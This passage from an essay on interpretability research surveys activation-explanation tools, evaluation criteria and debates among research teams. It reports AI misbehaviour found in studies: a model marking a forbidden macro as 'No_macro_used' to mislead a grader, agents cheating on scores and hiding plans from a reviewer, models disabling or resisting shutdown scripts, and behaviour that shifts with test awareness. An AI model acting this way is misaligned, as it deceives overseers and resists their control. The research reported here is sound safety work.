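Besides reconstruction, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests where they could anticipate what the activation should contain. Scores on all five rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. They acknowledge that a language model given the original text would probably score highly on all five, so the tests are useful for comparing NLAs with one another but cannot show that anyone needs one. They also gave NLAs to auditing agents investigating the model from the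 four-team audit. These agents could succeed without the training data, and they found the cause of the model's misbehaviour more often than the baselines did, a comparison that the human teams could not provide.

### Baselines that read the text

An activation contains a lot of information about the text that produced it, so a tool that describes activations might just recover the text and draw conclusions from it, which anyone with the transcript could do more easily. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested for this problem on the datasets that earlier researchers had used. On some tasks, descriptions of activations seemed to add nothing to what the describing model could learn from the input text. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, give the same problem as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

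Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model has but does not report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text, which is the simplest baseline. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. Someone auditing a small model could ask a larger one to read the transcript, but no stronger model would be available for auditing the most capable model of its time.

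The most demanding comparison came from people who had built some of these tools. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs help explain behaviour that nobody planted. In one example, Gemma 3 27B explains a short program containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 answers, the model said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the code actually returns 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 answers, so the misleading names were largely responsible.

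An automated procedure found thousands of such cases and ran the edits. The researchers then gave Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. They counted the claim that the edit would change the behaviour as true if the behaviour's frequency had moved by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it had moved by 15 or less. Some versions of the predictor could also use one of the three tools up to five times.

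None of the tools improved the predictions on either model studied. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool. The tools did change some answers, but the good and bad changes cancelled out. For edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's output usually mentioned both the thing edited and the behaviour, but it stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

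Karvonen, Ong and colleagues suggest that the same tools had helped in audits because narrow training leaves an out-of-place concept in the activations. An auditor can find the secret word "tree" by looking for a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. For a natural mistake like the one about `randomNum`, the cause is already in the prompt, and the auditor needs to know which part of the prompt mattered. Success in a blind audit may therefore overstate how well a tool would find natural flaws.

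The result is also limited because anyone with the model could have run the edit directly, so the test is a proxy for questions that nobody can check. Bazzani and Mossing also suggest that the activations may contain little about what a model would have done with a different prompt. A tool could be poor at predicting the effects of edits and still be good at showing, for example, that a model represents its situation as a test.

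### Explanations with invented details

NLA explanations often contain false claims. For example, an explanation may say that a text about a Korean dynasty mentions a particular king when it does not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. They therefore advise reading the explanations for themes. However, they could check only claims about the input text, and the more interesting claims are about what the model is thinking.

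The loss does little to prevent invention, because an explanation with the wrong king from the right dynasty still gives the reconstructor most of the information it needs. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) had a monitor model compare the true account of an activation with eight alternatives. When the alternatives described other activations, the true account won all 320 comparisons. When they were fluent versions of the same account with one, two or four claims made false, it won only 56% to 64%, where guessing would give 50%. An NLA's text can therefore be very informative about which activation it describes, even though a reader can barely tell its true details from invented ones.

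Researchers disagree about whether longer training makes this worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat on Claude models. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased during training on three families of open models, even as the explanations became more useful for predicting behaviour. The models and measures differ, so both findings could be right. To address the problem, Chen trained the verbalizer to describe the whole range of activations that would fit its text. This preserved the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported details.

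Bazzani and Mossing found a further problem with using reconstruction to measure progress. Results on all their tests improved during the first 100 steps of the main training. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the NLAs got worse at revealing when a book was written and which technique a model had used on a maths problem. They think this happens because the verbalizer has limited space and drops information that does little for reconstruction. They also tried rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Over a long training run this made the explanations vague and full of hedges, so they used it only for the last 50 steps, where it made claims more accurate and did little harm apart from weakening detection of concepts they had injected.

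### Interpretability in pre-release tests

Companies have nevertheless used these methods on models they were about to release, usually to check whether a model behaved well in a safety test because it recognised the test, a question that blind audits avoid. Testers can read the model's output when it mentions being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with the model in September 2025, includes a section on inhibiting the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. According to Transformer's news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, Anthropic found that representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training and were active when the model read emails written to tempt it into blackmail. When researchers inhibited these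 representations, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a commentary on Google DeepMind's new programme, reports that subtracting one such representation raised the measured rate of misalignment from 0% to 8%.

After this result, a score of 0% no longer meant that the model would never misbehave in that situation. But Anthropic still released Sonnet 4.5, and the 8% does not measure how the model behaves with real users. Steering might have revealed what the model does when it believes a situation is real, or it might have weakened its caution in general. Even a control with random directions cannot rule out that the chosen direction also represents something besides suspicion of a test, and nobody knows the true rate of misbehavior to compare with.

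By 2026, Anthropic's auditors were also using NLAs. In the safety test where Claude Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer, the model declined and never mentioned a test, but an NLA explanation described the scenario as feeling "constructed". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check what the model believed, so they checked whether the NLA readings varied as test awareness would be expected to. The readings showed awareness more often in tests than in real use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. The readings flagged two of 50 transcripts of real programming work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

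That is reasonable evidence that the readings track something related to tests, but weaker evidence that the model believes it is being tested, because an NLA reading might reflect a prompt's resemblance to a benchmark even if the model doesn't act on it.

Auditors also used NLAs on behaviour that looked deceptive. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one anyway and added a variable called `No_macro_used` with the value `True`. The NLA explanations described this as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's output never mentioned a grader. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers found similar hidden reasoning about graders during the training of Claude Opus 4.8.

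In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, and that this awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. Anthropic calls the trend worth watching closely. To know that the effects are modest, the company needs some way to change the model's awareness and observe the result, so interpretability has become part of the evidence for this safety judgement.

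The clearest practical result was the discovery of faulty training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations suggested that the model took the user for a non-native speaker, which led the auditors to suspect its training examples. They then found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. A developer can remove such data, and anyone can confirm the problem by reading the examples, without having to trust the NLA.

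Even this case does not show that the NLA was necessary. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues looked at four published case studies, including this one, and found that Opus could guess the cause each time from a description of the behaviour alone. An auditor still has to work out which of several guesses is right, and the NLA may have saved time there. To measure this, a company could have two groups audit the same model before release, one with interpretability tools and one without, and compare what they find and how long it takes. Without such a comparison, we cannot tell from a list of successful cases how often the tools led auditors to false conclusions, or how many of the findings the auditors would have made without them.

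### Agents that optimise the score

The choice of criterion matters more when AI agents do the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a paper published in August from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, in small open models. Public benchmarks already existed for each failure. Unlike in a blind audit, nobody had planted the failures and the agents did not have to discover them.

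An agent proposed a training method, used it on the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. On each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

If the untrained model scores 0.6 out of 1 and the trained one 0.8, the method has closed half the gap. The agents worked on three to five benchmarks per failure and tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, its geometric mean is 0, while its ordinary average is 0.33. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

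The agents found methods that improved the scores on all ten failures. The best-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods beat the untrained model on almost every failure in Petri, an automated audit in which one language model holds long conversations with another to provoke bad behaviour.

The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had proposed one. But the agents could revise their methods after seeing scores, and the people could not, so Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison.

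Their figure for the agents is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck has probably inflated it. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a standard error of two points, the highest-scoring one would typically look about five points better than it was. The Petri result does not have this problem, since the researchers used Petri only after they had chosen the method.

In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it raised the model's alignment score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. The agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so this result is less informative about other kinds of misbehaviour than the earlier one, where Petri was an independent check.

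A monitor also found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Other agents copied a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the reported methods came from a detected cheat. The researchers add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

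These precautions were possible because the failures were easy to measure. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, and the researchers needed several benchmarks, a hidden one and a separate audit to tell real improvements from superficial ones. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry that where no such checks exist, automated research could produce a convincing safety case containing errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

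Interpretability has many questions of this kind. An agent told to improve NLAs by lowering their reconstruction error would probably succeed, but Bazzani and Mossing's results suggest that some of the abilities auditors want would get worse in the process.

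## What researchers say about why they moved and which criteria they propose

An automated researcher improves whatever score people give it, so people still have to choose the score and decide when to drop a method. Since 2025, interpretability researchers have argued publicly about both decisions, and some have explained why they left a topic. Their explanations are evidence about whether research waves end because of results or because of mood.

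### Reasons researchers give for leaving

When Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its new programme in December 2025, it gave three reasons for the change. Models had become far more capable, so researchers could now study behaviour such as deception and awareness of being tested in real systems. The team was disappointed with its own and others' progress in reverse-engineering whole networks. And most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that matters today, which involves large models, long reasoning and many steps.

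The disappointment is a response to results, and to some extent so is the complaint about techniques. But more capable models would have drawn people to new topics even if SAEs had worked well. The team also advises researchers to prefer neglected topics, where more of the easy discoveries remain, and thinks a large impact is much easier to achieve with reasoning models than with SAEs. Someone who follows this advice will leave a crowded topic whether or not its method works. They may leave with enthusiasm rather than fatigue, but the original question stays open.

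The team's account suggests that results, rather than mood, led it to move away from SAEs. It spent much of 2024 working on them. In the first six months after Bricken and colleagues published their 2023 paper, it says it learned little about whether SAEs could give an interpretable version of any activation. It learned far more from tasks such as detecting harmful intent, and doubts it could have decided with any confidence without those tasks. If this is accurate, the team kept working on SAEs while the evidence was uninformative and left once it became clearer.

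Team members wrote this after the decision, though, and people tend to remember the reasons that make a decision look orderly. They deny that they changed course to prove themselves useful to Google, but they would probably deny it even if it were true. Public statements are also a biased sample, because groups that drift to another topic rarely publish an explanation.

### Citations, reviews and headcounts

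Orgad and colleagues report two findings that draw on data about the whole field rather than one team's memory. The first comes from Mosbach and colleagues (2024), who studied how researchers cite interpretability papers. According to Orgad and colleagues, people cite these papers mostly for their ideas, and most citations do not credit the papers with changing how someone trains, designs or evaluates a model.

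That finding describes how people use interpretability research and gives little evidence about why researchers abandon a method. Interpretability grew quickly during the same years, so limited practical use did not by itself deter people. Citations also miss some use, since a developer can adopt an idea without citing anyone.

The second finding is that 21.8% of submissions to a workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML 2025, a large machine-learning conference, had at least one reviewer who called them not actionable enough. The number is hard to interpret because it depends on how many reviewers read each paper. If three reviewers each independently raised the complaint about 8% of papers, about 22% of papers would receive it at least once. The workshop probably attracted authors who had thought about practical use, which would lower the figure, but it also told reviewers to look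 for practical use, which would raise it. One workshop in one year cannot show a trend, and reviewers' complaints about a paper are not researchers' reasons for leaving a topic.

Counts of SAE papers or of people working on SAEs could show when interest fell, but papers appear months after the work began, so a fall in 2026 might reflect decisions from 2025. Even exact dates would not show why interest fell. A decline after the negative results of early 2025 could reflect a response to those results, a move to reasoning models, or boredom that happened to set in at the same time.

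Better evidence would come from asking researchers, before a major comparison, what result would make them stop, and then checking a year later who had stopped. Results would explain the departures if people left only when their own condition was met, but not if they left regardless. The citation figures, review figures and retrospective statements cannot be used to tell these cases apart, so the claim about mood remains largely untested.

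### Pairing a distant goal with a task

Google DeepMind's proposal is meant to make such decisions easier. Under it, researchers pair their distant goal, the North Star, with a proxy task they can attempt today, as in these examples from the team.

| North Star | Proxy task |
|---|---|
| Identify hidden goals in powerful future systems | Train a model to have a known goal, then have people or agents who do not know it try to find it |
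| Detect deception in future systems | Detect lies that models tell in natural settings, for instance when someone asks whether they faked test results |
| Stop models acting differently when tested | Suppress awareness of testing in a current model that shows it |
| Control what fine-tuning teaches when a misleading cue cannot be removed | Train on data where every example contains the cue, and stop the model learning it without changing the data |
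| Understand what a model learns in reasoning training | Recover the reasoning model's performance from the model it was trained from, with as little help as possible |

In projects the team calls *focused*, researchers start from a goal and a task like these and try methods until one works. In the project on misleading cues, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang tried several methods and datasets without success. They then succeeded by removing the directions for the unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training.

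*Exploratory* projects start from curiosity. The researchers pick a promising setting and set a time limit. The team itself aims for two weeks. Every few days they step back and ask whether they have found anything. At the end they look for a proxy task that would confirm the finding, and they may design it to fit what they found. If they cannot find one, they should stop. They may extend the period only once, with a new limit.

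The last pair in the table came from an exploratory project by Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin. They compared a reasoning model with its base model, token by token, on text the reasoning model had written. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. When they let the base model continue from "Wait", it corrected itself reasonably well. They therefore guessed that reasoning training mostly teaches a model *when* to go back. To test this, they let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to signal when to reconsider. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

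The test that confirms a finding has to make sense without interpretability terms. The team considers an SAE latent with a causal effect and a label about testing to be weak evidence. Stronger evidence would be that adding a vector made from test-related prompts changes how often a model resorts to blackmail. This rule excludes the internal metrics that much of the SAE wave relied on.

The time limit helps researchers decide where to spend effort, but it is much less useful for settling whether an idea is right. Suppose one idea in ten is good, and a good idea shows promise within two weeks half the time, while a bad one never does. After two weeks without promising results, the chance that the idea is good falls from 10% to about 5%. A researcher with other untested ideas should switch, but has hardly refuted this one. If every group in a wave followed the rule sensibly, the wave could end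 with the method's value still unknown.

The programme also advises researchers to try simple methods first, and the team did so when it studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The model was solving maths problems and had been instructed both to finish them and to allow the shutdown. Researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that the conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, it always complied, and they did not go on to examine its activations. The explanation may not cover other models, since Palisade, a research group that also studies shutdown resistance, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resist even with the clearer instruction.

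Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic works differently. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way. One project began with the vague question of what a chat model's "Assistant" character is, and the researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal. They found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character, and only then looked for tasks, such as testing whether strengthening that direction makes the model harder to jailbreak. A two-week limit with one short extension might have ended the project before they found anything.

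The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey's group has good reasons to relax the rules, because the group gets early access to new models and has unusually good judgement about what to pursue. That seems plausible, but good judgement is easiest to recognise after a project succeeds, and most researchers want to believe they have it.

### Judging work by the decisions it enables

Orgad and colleagues propose calling interpretability work *actionable* if it produces insights that inform or guide actions toward goals outside interpretability. This standard does not depend on concerns about future AI. An action is a decision that people would not have made without the insight, such as a developer's change to the training data or a doctor's choice about whether to trust a diagnosis.

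They rate work on two scales. *Concreteness* is how precisely the researchers specify the action. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low, and an exact procedure scores high. *Validation* is how well they have tested whether the action helps. Early work that described parts of a transformer as a store of keys and values scores low on both scales, but it led others to develop methods for editing the facts a model has learned. Those methods score high on both. Some work is concrete but untested, such as some proposals for checking what scientific models have learned.

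In a 2025 robotics study, researchers estimated how much each training demonstration helped or harmed a robot's performance, then tested the estimates by acting on them. After removing the demonstrations rated harmful, they matched or exceeded the best existing results with 33% of the original data. Readers can judge this result without an opinion on how the estimates work.

Orgad and colleagues turn the two scales into a checklist. Researchers should define the problem they want to solve, say who would act on the result, specify the action, carry it out themselves, and test it on large models and natural data. To count as a success, the action should beat standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning. It should also work across settings and random seeds, leave the model's other abilities intact, and give the intended audience explanations they can use.

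The comparison with prompting and fine-tuning is the most demanding criterion. AxBench applied it to steering, and SAE latents failed. The requirement that people would not have made the decision otherwise is harder to check. The NLA that led auditors to Claude's faulty training data looks like a success by this definition, but nobody ran the same audit without the NLA to see whether auditors would have found the data anyway.

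The checklist also doesn't specify when a method has failed. Orgad and colleagues say that exploratory work with no action attached remains essential, and they are probably right to protect it. But this exemption means supporters of a disappointing method can always describe it as exploratory. Researchers therefore can't use the checklist to settle a dispute about a method that has had few successes, though they can use it to recognize the successes that do occur.

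### Shared reviewing

Researchers can take years to agree on how even very small networks work. In 2023, researchers explained how networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic, compute their answers. In 2024, a second team proposed a different explanation. Both papers had passed peer review. In 2025, a third team showed that each explanation was partly right and gave a broader one that covered both.

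In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) say the first two papers cannot be compared because their methods differ. They want a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticisms of published work at any time. Useful practices from these discussions would become guidelines that the community could keep revising. Auditors would then trace each claim back to the experiments and assumptions it depends on.

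Their sample guidelines are familiar from the SAE dispute. Researchers should run a method on random models or scrambled labels to see whether its score drops. They should test it on randomly chosen data and report the failures. Anyone who claims that a latent represents a concept should check how many occurrences of the concept the latent misses.

These ideas were not new. Adebayo and colleagues proposed tests on randomised networks for image classifiers in 2018, and Bricken and colleagues tried a version on a one-layer language model in 2023. But it was 2025 before Heap and colleagues showed, across a range of model sizes, how often label scores fail the test. The delay suggests that the field needed people to run known checks more than it needed a list of them. A platform might help by showing which checks are missing, if enough researchers use it.

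Lan and colleagues warn against treating their guidelines as proof of quality, and think nobody should rely on an audit system before it has been tested in practice. They point to precedents such as the reporting standard that biologists adopted for microarray experiments. A reporting standard makes results comparable, but supporters and sceptics of SAEs would still have to decide how much it should count against SAEs when they lose a comparison.

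### A competition with a hidden answer

Štefánik and colleagues propose something closer to a shared test. Their competition asks whether a model that solves an olympiad-level maths problem would still solve it after somebody changed the problem slightly. Mathematicians write each solution as a short program, so the organisers can change the numbers and compute the new answer automatically. The label for a problem $X$, a model $M$ that solved it and a type of change $\Delta$ is

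$$S(X, M, \Delta) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } M \text{ fails on most changed versions of } X \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Participants submit a program that predicts this label, and their score is the share of correct predictions on hidden problems. The organisers leave out cases where the model's answers are too inconsistent to give a clear label.

This meets several conditions that the SAE comparisons did not. The organisers fix the labels and the score in advance, keep the test problems private and limit the number of submissions. Teams may use weights, activations, token probabilities or other statistics, so the rules do not favour interpretability. SAEs are expensive to train on large models, so a separate track for models with fewer than ten billion parameters gives them a fair chance.

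The organisers have already tried two baselines on one eight-billion-parameter model. A probe on the activations at the last input token reached 58% accuracy, and a classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasons reached 69%. Guessing would give 50%. They report margins of 7.5 and 10.1 percentage points. In this small trial, the confidence classifier did at least as well as the activation probe.

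The final ranking may be less decisive than the set-up suggests. The organisers expect about 240 test cases, made from 30 problems and at least eight models. Even if the cases were independent, a score of 69% would be uncertain by about six points either way, and cases that share a problem or a model are not independent. Two submissions a few points apart could easily swap places on new problems.

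The competition's goal is also a proxy, since anyone can find out whether a model handles changed versions of these problems by running it on them. The organisers hope that a good predictor would reveal whether a model reasons soundly in cases nobody has tested. A winning predictor that relies on confidence alone would help people choose a model, but would give little support to the claim that researchers need to look inside one. The organisers plan to publish the results on 1 December 2026.

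### Whether a proxy stays close to its goal

An old objection to proxy tasks is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops tracking a goal once people optimise for it. One example from interpretability is the NLAs that lost useful abilities as their reconstruction improved.

Lindsey's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how easily this could happen in a safety test. His team wanted to know whether the model behaved worse when it did not suspect a test. If they had tried 200 steering vectors and kept the one that produced the most blackmail, they might have chosen a vector that simply makes the model more malicious, and learned nothing about test awareness. They therefore had to judge vectors by how well they suppressed awareness and ignore the blackmail rate. But several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without increasing blackmail, so the researchers could not tell from this safer measure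 which vector to trust.

The DeepMind team accepts that a proxy can diverge from the goal. It advises researchers to keep asking how this could happen, to test on different data, and to replace the proxy if it stops tracking the goal. When the best available task is very poor, the team recommends waiting. For example, it considers detecting deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words extremely important, but doubts that anyone can study it productively before such models exist in a clearer form.

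This reply works better for a team than for a field. Researchers cannot compare a proxy directly with its North Star, because the North Star concerns systems that do not exist yet. They have to judge whether success on the task would bring them closer to the goal, and careful people can disagree. Supporters and sceptics who disagree about how often a useful method passes a test will probably also disagree about whether the test has drifted.

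### Curiosity and payoffs nobody can predict

Another objection is that nobody can say in advance what important science will be good for. David Bau, who runs a mechanistic interpretability laboratory, raised it against the pragmatic programme at a NeurIPS workshop on the field, using the example of Galileo's telescope. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) recounts that by 1600 the glassmakers of Murano were making spectacles that helped people read. After the spyglass was invented, Galileo built better versions with Murano lenses and showed the Venetian Senate how to spot distant ships, and the senators doubled his salary. He then pointed the instrument at the sky, for which there was no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

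Bau compares pragmatic interpretability to spectacles, which he calls life-changing, and lie detection is one of his laboratory's three aims. But he thinks it is more important for interpretability to help people understand what AI systems know. He also defends studying models just to learn what thinking is. In one paper he recommends, Lisa Schut and colleagues extract chess concepts from an AI system and teach them to human players. Orgad and colleagues list the same work as an example of concrete, tested results, so at least some research meets both his standard and theirs.

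A reader objected that Galileo had not been idly curious, because he hoped the telescope would help settle the great debates of his time. Bau agreed and edited the text to mention the dispute about whether the Earth orbits the Sun. Galileo's observations were so important because they could provide evidence for or against rival theories that people already held. Another reader suggested that curiosity grows when people see a prospect of definite answers. On this reading, Galileo is an example of how a clear question can stimulate curiosity, even when nobody can foresee a practical use for the answer.

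Richard, a reader of the DeepMind post, made a stronger version of the objection. He asked people to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and then considering only plans that would work within ten years. He feared that reasoning about impact steers people away from the discoveries that matter most.

Members of the DeepMind team disagree about how much undirected work to support, but they want some of the field to do it. Their claim is about which kind of work the next researcher should choose. They expect curiosity-driven work to be over-represented because many researchers enjoy it most. They also think most long-term progress consists of shorter steps that people can check. Another reader replied to Richard that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements.

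Newton, Darwin and Galileo are poor evidence for either side, because people remember them because they succeeded. Comparing the two strategies would require knowing how many undirected and how many directed projects failed, and nobody in the exchange offered such figures. Still, the objection identifies a real drawback of downstream criteria. A test that new ideas must pass within weeks will reject some that would have succeeded after years, and the researchers who apply it will never find out which ones.

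### The case for full understanding

The DeepMind team no longer aims for near-complete reverse-engineering itself, though it considers that goal one reasonable bet among several. Days later, Leo Gao, a researcher on OpenAI's interpretability team, defended the goal in a personal statement, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that understanding a network's mechanism can separate hypotheses that look the same from outside, such as whether or not a model is scheming. He compares this to debugging a program with a tool that displays its internal state instead of adding print statements one at a time. He also expects advanced AI to look very different from current models, and argues that people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will fail.

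Gao also argues that this work has good feedback, and names two kinds of test. In the first, researchers explain in words when each feature of a model is active, predict its activity from the explanation alone, and put the predicted values back into the model. If the explanations are right, the model should perform as well as before. In the second, they identify a circuit and use interventions to check that it is necessary and sufficient for the model's behaviour.

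As evidence of progress, Gao compares two circuits. The one that researchers found in 2022 for indirect object identification has more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. His team's newer method explains behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is harder because the new method trains a sparser model from scratch instead of explaining an existing one, but he thinks the technique could be extended.

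Gao says that every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests the field can think of, so researchers use weaker tests and should gradually make them stricter. A first pass on one of the strongest tests would be impressive, but while every method fails them, they can't be used to separate promising methods from hopeless ones. Weaker tests can rank methods now, but the SAE wave showed how a weak test can reward the wrong thing. To address this, Gao says the field should value rigour more, so that researchers get credit for explaining the same behaviour under a harder test.

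One reader doubted that the goal of full understanding is coherent. If it means that a person can answer any question about a model, the person would have to hold more detail than anyone can. If it means answering one question at a time, the person would still need to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model undermines the answer. If it means only an answer more reliable than a pragmatic method would give, the reader saw no reason to call it ambitious. The reader still liked most of the research Gao listed and wanted it to continue.

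Another reader's reason to continue relates to Goodhart's law. When developers use a simple signal from a model's activations to correct the model, training then favors changes that hide whatever produced the signal. A deeper understanding might let developers find and fix the cause of the problem. This seems right in principle, but it depends on developers reaching that understanding before they need it.

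Gao and the DeepMind team both want empirical tests but disagree mainly about which ones count. The DeepMind team would judge reverse-engineering by what it achieves on outside tasks and gives no credit for a lower reconstruction error. Gao would accept increasingly strict tests of whether an explanation matches the model. He would count a perfect explanation of GPT-1, a small language model from 2018, as a triumph, though it might achieve little on the DeepMind team's outside tasks. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, published the same month in response to both posts, argues that each side gets something important right and misses something.

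These positions fit the explanation that researchers split according to what they want. The DeepMind team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, Gao wants knowledge that outlasts current models, and Bau wants to know what thinking is. All three knew of the disappointing results but drew different conclusions about what to do next. But people can also choose a goal that suits the work they already enjoy, and their statements don't rule that out.

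### Whether the record is better than sceptics think

Christopher Potts, the AxBench co-author, defends the field's record against outright dismissal. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), written for a meeting that Anthropic and the start-up Goodfire organised, lists cases where analysis led to better models. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of visualising an image classifier to build a more accurate one. The discovery of induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue repeated patterns, led to better versions of a rival architecture. Researchers who noticed odd tokens in image models improved those models by adding spare tokens.

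These cases are good evidence against the claim that interpretability has never improved a model. Potts also argues that all major innovations in AI derive from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. He counts informal study of attention and position encoding as interpretability in a broad sense. Under that definition, almost any improvement that began with a close look at a model supports the field, and it is hard to imagine what would count against it. The specific cases are stronger evidence than the general claim, but none of them involves SAEs.

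Potts is more critical on safety, where he felt he still had no success story. His example is the version of GPT-4o that flattered users to an extreme. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuits or activations to do this. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and fund interpretability as a long-term investment.

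He wrote this in August 2025, a month before Anthropic reported steering Sonnet 4.5 against test awareness. That work and the later discovery of faulty training data are better examples than he had. The comparison he would want, with an equally serious effort that doesn't use interpretability, is still missing.

Potts also reminds discouraged researchers that people once dismissed number theory and neural networks as irrelevant. This argument has the same weakness as the examples of Newton and Galileo, since it leaves out fields that stayed irrelevant. His practical advice is more useful. He wants researchers to develop deeper theory, analyze things people care about, make more concrete improvements to models, and rely less on AI safety to justify the field.

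### Standards that are still changing

In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe the scope and standards of interpretability as still evolving. They offer a framework that judges a claim on five dimensions: whether attributed effects match the effects of real interventions, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, whether it is stable across random seeds and rewordings, whether the components are causally responsible, and whether the explanation helps people. They measure the last of these partly by prediction:

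$$\text{utility} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

If people predict a model's behaviour correctly 70% of the time with an explanation and 62% without one, the explanation's utility is 8 percentage points. This measure is close to the human-grounded tests that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017.

Researchers who follow the framework would first define the behaviour and the success criteria. They would then choose baselines such as random directions, single neurons and supervised probes, repeat the analysis with different settings, and report results on all five dimensions, including unfavourable ones. An SAE paper written this way would have had to show whether its latents reappear when training starts from a different seed, and whether switching them off changes the behaviour they supposedly explain.

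Barez and colleagues do not say how many points of utility would be enough. They concede that such thresholds may lack theoretical grounding and will need calibration against experience, and they call the framework a starting point for standardisation. Testing all five dimensions, especially with human participants, may also be too expensive for large studies. Lan and colleagues likewise write that there is still no widespread agreement on what counts as good standards.

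The agreement among these proposals is less independent than it looks, because the same people worked on several of them. Fazl Barez led the survey, co-wrote the Orgad et al. and Lan et al. papers, and advises the maths competition. Michael Lan and Narmeen Oozeer also helped write the survey. People who disagree about the field's direction provide better evidence that it lacks an accepted standard. Gao, who wants full understanding, admits that he has no watertight definition of it. The DeepMind team, which abandoned that goal, could not work out what a lower reconstruction error implies about an SAE's usefulness.
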